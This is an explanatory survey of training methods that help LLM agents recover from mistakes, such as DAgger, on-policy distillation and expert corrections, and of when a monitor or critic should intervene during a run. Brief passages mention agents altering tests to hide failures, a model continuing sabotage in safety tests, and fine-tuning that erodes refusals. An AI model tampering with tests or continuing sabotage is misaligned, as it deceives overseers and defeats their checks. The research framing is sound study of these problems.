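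The first round normally uses $\beta_1 = 1$, which makes it ordinary imitation. The teacher can also keep choosing some of the actions in the next few rounds. This helps because early students make many mistakes that later ones won't, so the teacher's answers for the resulting states soon stop being useful. Even so, Ross and colleagues found that giving the student full control from the second round often worked best.

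Here is part of one round on the deleted-file example, with the teacher's share at one half and a copy of the file in version control:

| Step | Who acts | Action in the run | Teacher's answer, added to the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Teacher | Searches the code for the file's name | The same search |
| 6 | Student | Deletes the file | Open the file and read it |
| 10 | Student | Writes an invented time-out value into the code | Restore the file from version control |
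| 11 | Teacher | Restores the file | The same command |
| 12 | Student | Reruns the test | Remove the invented value |

The answer at step 6 shows the student how to avoid the mistake, and the answers from step 10 onwards show how to repair it. After retraining, the student makes different mistakes, and the next round collects answers for those.

The example also shows why the teacher's share of the steps has to fall. If the teacher takes half the steps, the student takes ten in a row only about 0.1% of the time, so the long series of failed repairs in the original run would almost never occur. If the teacher takes a tenth of the steps, the student takes ten in a row 35% of the time.

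DAgger produces both more training data and different data, and either could explain its benefits. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, a 2026 robotics paper, separates the two effects. A robot controller succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes when trained on 26,373 labelled states from the teacher's runs, and in 87.8% when trained on the same number from a student's runs. Quadrupling the number of labels from the teacher's runs raised success only to 78.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from which states the teacher labelled.

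### DAgger for software agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the method to agents that fix problems in real software projects. They mixed teacher and student actions in two ways. In turn-level mixing, a weighted random choice before each turn determines whether the teacher or the student acts. In the other, the student starts the run and the teacher finishes it, and the student's part grows as training proceeds. In both, the teacher supplies an action at every turn for the student to learn from.

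The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters and the teacher had 30 billion. They trained on 2,338 tasks, and the researchers tested them on the 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that would run on their system:

| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
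| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger, teacher finishes the run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn-level mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-level mixing beat the best alternative, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 points for one student and 3.6 for the other, or about 18 and 17 tasks. Treating the scores as independent samples gives each difference a standard error of nearly 3 points. Neither gain would be convincing alone, though it helps that both students improved by a similar amount. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair because that method trained on only 293 tasks.

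The researchers also measured distribution shift directly. They let the 4-billion student attempt 100 tasks and compared its predictions with the teacher's at every point in its own runs. Their measure is the reverse KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_e) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_e(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_e$ is the teacher, and the divergence is zero if they make identical predictions. Under plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With both versions of DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This pattern is expected under covariate shift, because more practice in the teacher's situations doesn't necessarily bring the student closer to the teacher in the situations the student itself reaches.

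These students are weak by current standards. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified before any extra training. A student that starts at that level makes fewer and different mistakes, so it may gain more or less from DAgger than these students did.

### Whose states and whose answers

Other training methods differ from DAgger in who creates the situations and where the learning signal comes from:

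| Method | Who creates the states | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Teacher | Teacher's actions |
| DAgger | Teacher and student, with the student's share growing | Teacher's action in every state |
| Expert corrections | Student at first, then teacher | Teacher's actions after the switch |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student's actions, scored by the teacher's probabilities |
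| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | Student | Student's actions, scored by the result |
| Verification and repair | Student up to its first complete solution, then teacher | Teacher's checks and repairs |

On-policy expert corrections are a method from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. A student model begins a task, and at a randomly chosen turn a teacher model takes over and finishes it without being told about the switch. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the teacher then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

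Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs that passed the project's tests and trained the student on the teacher's part of each. Their 32-billion-parameter student scored 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified before this training. Training on 3,000 ordinary teacher runs raised the score to 36.0%, while training on 2,000 ordinary runs and 961 corrected ones raised it to 40.0%. In early experiments, training on corrected runs alone worked less well than training on the mixture.

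Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* why the team did not use DAgger unchanged. Tests can check a finished run but not a single suggested action. Asking the teacher at every step also takes more computation, because each model must process the history again after a switch. The drawback of having the teacher finish the run is that many of the later states result from the teacher's own actions.

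On-policy distillation leaves the student in control throughout. The teacher takes no actions, but its probabilities provide a score for each one the student takes:

$$w(s,a) = \ln\frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose the student deletes the configuration file with probability 0.6, and the teacher would delete it with probability 0.006. The score is −4.6, so training makes the deletion less likely. If the teacher would restore a deleted file with probability 0.5 and the student with probability 0.001, restoring it would score +6.2. But the student gets that score only when it restores the file, which happens about once in a thousand attempts.

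Reinforcement learning on outcomes has the same difficulty and a less detailed signal. A common version compares several attempts at one task and reinforces those that did better than average. If all of them fail, there is nothing to reinforce. For the untrained 8-billion-parameter student above, all eight attempts in a group would fail at least 53% of the time, assuming its 7.7% success rate also held on the training tasks. Stronger models recover by chance more often, so this kind of training has more successes to reinforce.

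### Rare recoveries

*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' mistakes in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, where a planning program can compute the shortest remaining route to the goal. The paper calls an action a pivotal mistake if it makes this route longer or makes the task impossible. Across three models, 59% of failed runs contained a pivotal mistake. The first typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30, and the agents then wasted 18 to 21 more turns on average.

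The researchers replayed 72 failed runs by an 8-billion-parameter model. Without help, the model succeeded in 8% of the replays. Replacing the first pivotal mistake with the right action raised the success rate to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying the right action for the next two turns helped almost as much, raising the rate to 58%.

This confirms that one early action can determine the outcome of a run on tasks longer than the fact-network questions. But an agent in ALFWorld can usually put an object back where it found it, whereas some of the errors that Dokme and colleagues collected were impossible to repair.

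Standard on-policy distillation did little to teach these recoveries. It reduced failures from 79% to 56% of held-out tasks, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The median probability of the original mistake dropped from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the probability of the right action stayed below 1% at every pivotal turn tested. The student had mostly replaced one wrong action with another. The teacher in this test was a copy of the student with extra information, and a stronger teacher might have done better.

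In PivotOPD, a teacher provides the right action at the mistake and at each of the next few turns. A copy of the student receives that action as a hint and generates a full response, and the student then trains on the response without the hint. As in DAgger, the training data therefore includes the recovery action even if the student was unlikely to try it. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way recovered from pivotal mistakes more than three times as often as one trained with standard distillation. On SWE-bench Verified, PivotOPD raised another model's score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for standard distillation.

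### Learning to check and repair a solution

A student can also learn to recover at the end of a task, when it has a complete solution that may be wrong. Luo and colleagues examined what ten agents did at this point on Linux terminal tasks. They rebuilt each agent's first complete solution in a fresh environment and tested it, so they knew whether the agent's own checks had given the right result.

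Agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, but they detected only 61% of wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected. When an agent's checks found no problem, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. Many agents therefore need to check and repair their work better, and prompting them to check more often would add little.

To teach this, the researchers let the student work until it had a complete solution and then handed control to a stronger teacher. They told the teacher to check the solution, repair any defect and check again. They kept the runs that ended in success, removed this instruction from the record, and trained the student only on the teacher's part. For comparison, they trained the same students on complete teacher runs for the same tasks:

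| Student | Test | Before training | Complete teacher runs | Checking and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal tasks | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal tasks | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Terminal tasks | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
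| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

None of the training tasks came from SWE-bench. Training the students to imitate complete teacher runs made them worse on that benchmark, while training them on checks and repairs mostly preserved the skills they already had.

These gains could come from the focus on checking or from using the student's own solutions. To separate the two, Luo and colleagues varied which model wrote the first solution but had the same teacher finish every run. Qwen3.5-9B scored 33.3% after training on continuations of its own solutions and 29.2% after training on continuations of the teacher's. Using the student's own solutions therefore accounts for about four points of the gain.

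### When the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable

All these methods assume that the teacher can handle the states the student reaches. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCOD*, found that this assumption can fail. In on-policy distillation on ALFWorld, the teacher assigned lower and lower probabilities to the student's responses as a run went on. For some small students, the divergence between student and teacher grew during training and the success rate fell to almost zero. The researchers conclude that accumulated errors had pushed the student into states the teacher could not handle, so the teacher's scores were poor guidance.

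Their remedy is to begin with short runs. At training step $n$, the student may take at most

$$k = k_{\text{start}} + \lfloor n/\eta \rfloor$$

turns. With $k_{\text{start}} = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, the limit rises by one turn every two training steps and reaches the full 30 turns at step 58. By then, the student has learned to handle the opening turns and should reach the later ones in better condition. In a second version, the environment starts from a point late in one of the teacher's successful runs. The student completes the last few turns, and later rounds start it further back.

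| Student | Full-length runs from the start | Short runs first | Last turns first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3% | 24–25% | 24–25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.9% | 38–39% | 38–39% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 82.1% | 86.4% |

The upper two students learned from a general model that solved 39.6% of the tasks, and the lower two learned from a specialised model that solved 85.7%. The method greatly improved the smallest Qwen3 student but barely helped the larger one.

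Later work complicates this account. *State-OPD* (2026) reports no collapse for Qwen3-1.7B with a different teacher, and the short-runs-first method scored about a point below ordinary distillation on average. It also tests the teacher's guidance by having the teacher take over from states the students had reached, after reading either the student's full history or only the actions and observations. For states reached by Qwen3-4B, leaving out the student's reasoning raised the teacher's success rate by 0.8 percentage points early in a run and by 20.3 points late in it.

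Part of the teacher's difficulty therefore comes from reading the student's mistaken reasoning, not from the state of the environment. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from its coding monitor's input for a similar reason. With this change to distillation, a student averaged 31.7% across five tests, up from 26.1% with the ordinary method, and a smaller student gained about two points. Each result comes from a single training run.

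The same experiments cast doubt on divergence as a measure of good guidance. When the teacher read the student's full history, its predictions moved closer to the student's in later turns, even as its guidance got worse. *ATOD* (2026) also found a smaller gap in later turns and warns that this need not mean the student has learned successfully. A teacher that starts continuing the student's reasoning will agree with the student more. The low divergence Li and colleagues measured could partly reflect this effect, although their success rates do not depend on it.

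Developers have other ways to limit the problem. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes first training a coding model on expert runs so that it starts closer to its teachers. During distillation, the software ends a run once the teacher's and student's most likely next tokens no longer overlap enough. This removes bad guidance, but also the states in which the student most needs help. *DTDD* (2026) instead has the teacher step in when the student and teacher diverge. It reports that this tends to help when the teacher can recover from the student's position and the student can learn from what the teacher does next.

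### Whether flawed runs teach the flaws

A run that contains a mistake and its repair could teach a student both. The usual protection is masking, which keeps the mistake in the text the student reads but doesn't train the student to produce it:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t m_t \,\ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The mask $m_t$ is 0 for steps the student should not imitate and 1 for the rest. In the deleted-file example, the deletion would get a 0 and the command that restores the file would get a 1. DAgger needs no mask because it trains the student on the teacher's answer instead of the student's own action.

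Lauffer and colleagues measured what happens without this protection. In their corrected runs, they normally masked everything the student did before the teacher took over. They also removed runs in which an agent repeated the same action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row.

| Training data | 7-billion student, SWE-bench Lite | 32-billion student, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
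| No further training | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Corrected runs, masked and filtered | 17% | 40.0% |
| Student's steps not masked | 17% | 31.8% |
| Repetitive runs not removed | 11% | 36.4% |

Training the larger student on its own steps as well removed almost all of the gain. The repetitive runs did harm even though they made up only 3.6% of the larger student's data and 8.5% of the smaller one's. All of these runs had passed the project's tests, so a correct result does not make a run safe to imitate.

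Masking works only if someone can identify the flawed steps. *SWE-Lego* (2026) masks steps that produced an error message, which improved its model by over 2 points. That rule would miss the deletion at step 6, which printed nothing. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) has a teacher judge each of the student's steps, but even the best judges often fail to find the first mistake in a long run.

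Lan and colleagues avoid both problems by restarting the student from several points in a teacher's failed run. If the student succeeds from one point and fails from the next, they infer that something harmful happened in between. They leave those steps out of training and look for a successful continuation from the damaged state. This would catch the deletion, provided the researchers can restore the environment to each point. On WebShop, the method reached a 62% success rate, compared with 53.6% for training on successful runs alone.

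There is also some evidence that practising repairs does not make students' first attempts worse. After the training by Luo and colleagues, the share of students' first complete solutions that were correct rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points. The students turned a correct solution into a wrong one in fewer than 2% of runs.

### Whether recovery carries over to harmful steps

An agent that learns to restore a deleted file might still not restore a test it had altered to hide a failure. Work on harmful requests suggests that the ability to recover from ordinary errors does not automatically extend to unsafe behavior. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-ReSET* that reasoning models can often correct their own errors in general problems but frequently fail to recover once an adversarial prompt has led them into unsafe reasoning.

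Training on skills can weaken safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. After only 100 harmless examples, one version of Llama 3.1 8B complied 85.7% of the time. Ten safety examples reduced the rate to zero. This suggests that the fine-tuning had disrupted the model's refusals without erasing what it had learned about harm. A developer who trains an agent to recover from coding errors should therefore retest its safety afterwards.

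Direct training in safety recovery began with fixed examples. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained chat models on answers that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse it. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The model starts from unsafe reasoning written by another model and gets a reward only if it overrides that reasoning and gives a safe answer. Safety also improved on ordinary prompts with no inserted reasoning.

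Another model's unsafe reasoning may differ from what the trained model would produce, a weakness DAgger addresses in imitation learning. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the model's own failures. During training, a separate safety model checks the model's reasoning and marks where it first becomes unsafe. The software saves the text up to that point and later has the model continue from there. The model earns a reward for ending safely and, on harmless requests, for answering instead of refusing. New failures replace old ones in the store, so the model keeps practicing on recent mistakes as it changes. The method made three models more robust, especially against kinds of attack absent from their training.

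*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) instead searches for the point from which the model is most likely to continue harmfully, and trains the model to return to a refusal from there. This training could cover dangerous states that the model rarely reaches by itself.

All four methods concern harmful text, where stopping is usually enough. An agent that has altered a test also has to restore it and tell the user. DAgger could provide examples of this, but only if the teacher responds well to a breach. A teacher that tends to continue sabotage, as Claude Mythos 5 did in some of AISI's tests, would sometimes label the next step of the sabotage as correct.

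Keeping only successful runs can also remove honest reports of failure from the training data. If the deleted file had no backup and nobody could reconstruct the missing value, the best response would be to stop and report the damage. That run would fail the test, so both Lauffer and colleagues and Luo and colleagues would have discarded it. *CarryOn* (2026), which uses DAgger to train agents on office and customer-service tasks, keeps the teacher's answers from unsuccessful runs as well, so such a report could remain.

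## When stepping in during a run helps and when it harms

Even a correct alarm helps only if a person or a program responds to it, and the response can ruin a run that would have succeeded.

### The choices after an alarm

The usual responses change different parts of the state:

| Response | Effect on the history | Effect on the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | Adds a message and leaves the mistake in place | None |
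| Replace the action before it runs | Adds the new action and its result | Prevents one change but repairs no earlier ones |
| Return to a saved state | Goes back to an earlier record, if the system saved one | Restores whatever the snapshot covers |
| Restart | Clears it | None, unless the harness also resets the files and services |
| Hand over to a person | Gives the person the record to read | Whatever the person repairs |

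Some safeguards combine these. SABER's, for example, asks the user to confirm each state-changing action before it runs.

If an alarm sounds at step 10 of the deleted-file run, just after the first unexplained errors, a warning won't bring the file back. Rolling back both the history and the files to step 5 undoes the deletion, but the agent may then delete the file again, as Gumaan's results on erased tool calls suggest.

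*AgentRewind* (2026) restores both parts of the state and reports higher success on long tasks. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) restores the environment but lets the agent keep a note on what failed and why. The note leaves out claims about the current state, because a claim such as "the file is missing" would be false after the restoration.

The saved state also has to be safe to resume from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) points out that restarting repeats completed work, while continuing from unchecked progress can carry errors forward. A snapshot from step 8 would restore the workspace exactly as it was, without the configuration file.

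### The break-even condition

Let $p$ be the share of flagged runs that would have failed if left alone. Let $r$ be the chance that stepping in rescues such a run, and $d$ the chance that it ruins a run that would have succeeded. Stepping in changes the success rate of flagged runs by

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is positive when $p(r+d) > d$, or

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.4. If 50 of 100 flagged runs would have failed, stepping in rescues 15 and ruins 10. If only 30 would have failed, it rescues 9 and ruins 14.

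The condition comes from *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), which defines the three quantities over all tasks, flagged or not. Its $d$ therefore depends both on how often the critic (the paper's name for the monitor) raises a false alarm and on how the agent reacts to one. Counting only flagged runs separates these two effects, so that a better critic raises $p$, while $r$ and $d$ mainly describe how the agent reacts.

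The condition also gives equal weight to ruining a run and rescuing one. If ruining a run counts twice as much as rescuing one, the threshold in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.57.

When interventions take time and money, monitors may need to be even more accurate. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors for robots that stop and reset after an alarm. One monitor caught 88% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, and acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only if that rate were 1.01% or lower.

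### One critic and three agents

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model to predict at each step whether a run would fail. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could step in up to three times per task.

The researchers tried both responses with and without calibration, an adjustment that makes the critic less overconfident. The last column gives the range across these four variants:

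| Test | Agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (research questions) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (questions requiring tools) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
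| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, the critic barely affected GLM-4.7 but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by at least 25 points. The only clear gain was for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, where that agent nearly always failed without the critic. No single test shows the critic clearly helping one agent and harming another.

Most of the difference between the agents probably comes from how they responded to interventions. Vasudev and colleagues attribute part of it to calibration, which cut interventions by 71% for GLM-4.7 and only 3% for MiniMax-M2.1. But without calibration, GLM-4.7 received 2.50 interventions per task, almost as many as MiniMax-M2.1's 2.78, and still matched its baseline when the system undid actions.

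A high AUROC did not prevent false alarms. In one round of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B solved 58 without help. The critic intervened three times each on 78 tasks, so it interrupted at least 36 that the agent would have solved alone. These interventions rescued 7 runs and ruined 11.

The researchers recommend measuring $p$, $r$ and $d$ in a pilot of about 50 tasks before switching such a system on. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B, the failure rate $p$ was 89%, $r$ was 12% and $d$ was 56%. The failure rate was above the resulting threshold of 82%, so they correctly predicted a gain. But the agent solved only about five of the 50 tasks in each round, so the estimate of $d$ is very rough.

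The paper's pooled counts of rescued and ruined runs are also hard to trust. For MiniMax-M2.1, it counts 61 rescued and 62 ruined, which would mean almost no net change, but the model's success rate fell sharply on both question-answering tests. The success rates are better evidence than the estimates of $r$ and $d$.

Better prediction alone would not help much. If the system had stepped in only on runs that would have failed, success on HotPotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. Choosing among finished runs, as Scout does, can't derail any of them, but it doesn't suit tasks where each attempt sends a real payment.

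### Whether an intervention is itself an unusual step

During training, agents may rarely receive a critic's warning or have an action reversed, so an intervention could push them into unfamiliar states, just as a mistake can.

Some results fit this idea. Intervening at a random 20% of steps lowered Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA from 57.0% to 48.3%, and intervening at 50% of steps lowered it to 41.7%. With the critic, MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer on 46.1% of HotPotQA tasks, up from 3.3%. One intervention often made the agent change strategy, which triggered more interventions until the agent ran out of steps.

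But a simpler explanation for the same results is that a critic's prediction of failure gives an agent good reason to doubt a correct answer, however familiar such warnings are. All the ruined runs came from tasks the agent would otherwise have solved within its first two steps. In one, the question was which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, and Qwen-3-8B had the answer immediately. After the critic intervened, the agent began to search, which triggered another intervention. The agent then ran out of steps without answering.

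Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on ALFWorld in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. They copied a run at a chosen point, then continued one copy with a refresh and the other without. The refresh was an extra "look" action that shows the agent its surroundings. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the two copies differed only in the refresh.

An immediate refresh turned 6 of 93 runs that would have succeeded into failures, although the information was correct and implied no criticism. Looking around is an ordinary action in ALFWorld, so even an ordinary interruption can do harm.

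Interruptions can also help regardless of their content. In another set of runs, the researchers gave agents an outdated observation and refreshed it four actions later. The refresh rescued ten runs, and eight of those still succeeded when the researchers hid what the "look" action returned.

Neither study measured how familiar the agents were with interventions, so the idea is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by training a copy of an agent on runs that contain interventions. If unfamiliarity causes the harm, $d$ should fall even when the agent's success without interventions stays the same.

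### Deciding when to step in

Xiao and colleagues also built a system that predicts whether a refresh will help. It estimates the chance of success without a refresh, $p_0$, and with one, $p_1$, and computes

$$u = (1-p_0)\,p_1 - \lambda\,p_0\,(1-p_1)$$

The first term is high when the run is likely to fail without a refresh and succeed with one. The second is high in the opposite case, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The researchers used $\lambda = 2$, so with $p_0 = 0.5$ and $p_1 = 0.6$, $u$ is −0.1 and the system doesn't refresh the run, even though a refresh would probably slightly raise the chance of success.

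In 300 test runs, this raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%. It rescued 11 runs, ruined 2, and never interrupted a run whose observations were correct. A simpler system that looked only for signs of a faulty observation, and stepped in about as often, raised success by 2.0 points. The difference between the two could be due to chance.

Waiting is another option, since agents often fix their own errors within a few steps. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor that reads up to five recent steps and estimates whether the agent will resolve an error unaided. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents never resolved, depending on the agent. They did not test whether stepping in on those errors would have helped. Waiting is a poor choice if the next few steps could do permanent damage.

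### Training the adviser

Another approach is to let the agent ask for help. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter adviser with reinforcement learning. They stopped a run partway, had the adviser write 16 pieces of advice, and let the agent continue once with each. The adviser earned a reward when the agent succeeded. In use, the agent could ask for advice up to three times per run.

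The table shows success on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages:

| Agent | No adviser | Kimi K3 as untrained adviser | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

Vasudev and colleagues argue that $r$ and $d$ depend mostly on the agent. But here, changing only the adviser turned a loss of 5.5 points into a gain of 9.3, so the quality of the advice matters too.

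The most useful advice also differed between agents. On a web research test, Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence and benefited most from search suggestions, while Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching and benefited most from being told to answer. One version of the trained adviser lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on this test from 48.8% to 44.5%.

### Detecting drift with fixed rules

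A language model that has to find problems and give advice may find problems that don't exist. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, separate the two jobs in a system called LivePlan. Fixed rules decide whether a coding agent has drifted, and only then does an adviser model suggest the next step. The rules look for four kinds of drift:

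| Drift | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped phase | The agent submits a fix without testing it | Block the action and advise |
| Oscillation | It cycles through the same commands or thoughts | Block the action and advise |
| Stagnation | It spends more than seven steps in a row on one phase, such as searching | Let the action run and advise |
| Repeated action | It reopens a file it has already read | Let the action run and advise |

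LivePlan's adviser is a stronger model than the agent, such as GPT-5.2-Codex advising DeepSeek-V3. LivePlan waits at least five steps between calls to the adviser and uses a standard message in the meantime. After five blocks in a row, it lets the agent proceed.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro, alone | SWE-bench Pro, with LivePlan | SWE-bench Verified, alone | SWE-bench Verified, with LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
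| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 34.1% | 38.2% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 28.4% | 37.8% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 58.0% | 74.2% | 79.2% |

LivePlan added an average of $0.08 to the cost of each task. The rules took a few milliseconds, and the adviser took between 6 and 40 seconds. DeepSeek-V3's runs on SWE-bench Pro grew from 16 to 30 steps because LivePlan discouraged shortcuts, while Gemini's shrank from 75 to 47.

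With only standard messages and no adviser model, the gains on SWE-bench Pro were 2 to 6 points instead of 5 to 15. Much of the benefit therefore comes from a stronger model's advice, which may not be available to an agent that already runs on a frontier model.

The rules helped mainly by preventing harm. On SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan rescued 92 runs and ruined 11 across the three agents. An adviser that stepped in every five steps rescued 99 but ruined 44. For MiniMax-M2.5, these counts imply a break-even threshold of about 23% with the rules and 41% without them.

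Some of these changes are due to chance. When Liu and colleagues ran the agents twice without LivePlan, 12% to 20% of tasks had a different outcome the second time. On the tasks that had the same outcome both times, LivePlan's gains were smaller, at 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points. In most of the ruined runs, the advice was correct but the agent failed to carry it out, so the researchers recommend training agents to follow advice given during a run.

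LivePlan's rules detect loops and skipped work, so they would probably not flag the deletion at step 6. They might flag the string of failed repairs that followed, but by then blocking the next action would not restore the file.

### Repairing harm that has already happened

Getting an agent back on course does not repair the damage it has already done. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied which repairs people prefer. Participants with programming skills read descriptions of harm caused by an agent, each with two written repair plans, and made 1,130 pairwise judgments between plans. They also rated each plan on eight qualities.

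People preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans. With the other ratings held equal, one extra point for speed or focus on a five-point scale raised the odds of choosing a plan by nearly 30%, while an extra point for comprehensiveness lowered them by 27%. Priorities also varied with the situation. For instance, respect for users' choices mattered more in mental health support.

These preferences are a weak guide to which repairs work. Agreement between two people judging the same pair was low (kappa 0.15). A plan's rated likelihood of success had no measurable effect on the choice. This is odd, and may mean the ratings overlapped too much to separate.

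The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has to repair harm on a Linux desktop within 15 or 50 steps. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet with sensitive employee data in a company-wide chat channel. To repair the harm well, the agent has to delete the message, check who still has access, share the file with the right team and explain the mistake.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten repair plans for each task, and a small model trained on the human judgments picked one. People preferred these repairs to the same agent's ordinary attempts about 67% of the time, a gain of 120 points on a chess-style rating scale. When GPT-4.1 chose the plan using a written list of the eight qualities, the gain was 75 points. These scores are relative, so they don't show how often the agent fully repaired the harm. The tasks also begin after someone has noticed the harm,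 and noticing it is often the hard part.

### Where saved states cannot help

Deleting the chat message doesn't make colleagues forget what they have read. Restoring a snapshot wouldn't either. Let $e^{\text{in}}$ be the part of the environment that the snapshot covers and $e^{\text{out}}$ everything else. Going back from step $t$ to step $k$ does this:

$$(h_t,\ e^{\text{in}}_t,\ e^{\text{out}}_t) \rightarrow (h_k,\ e^{\text{in}}_k,\ e^{\text{out}}_t)$$

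If the agent paid an invoice between the two steps, the money is still gone, but the payment is no longer in the agent's history, so it may pay again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues cite a security analysis that demonstrated such double payments. *ACRFence* (2026) lists reports of similar problems in widely used agent software, including emails sent twice. Its remedy is a log of irreversible actions that the restoration does not erase, so the system can check it before the agent acts again.

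Another approach is compensation, which means offsetting an earlier action with a new one, such as a refund. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) pairs actions with ways to undo them, logs what the agent does, and runs the matching undo actions in reverse order. If an agent booked a room and then paid for it, the system would refund the payment before cancelling the booking. The system follows the log instead of using a language model to work out what to undo.

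Compensation has limits too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work is difficult when other agents are acting at the same time. A refund can also fail if the agent no longer has permission to issue it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any rollback mechanism, and none tested rolling back a tool's effects after an agent's permission had lapsed.
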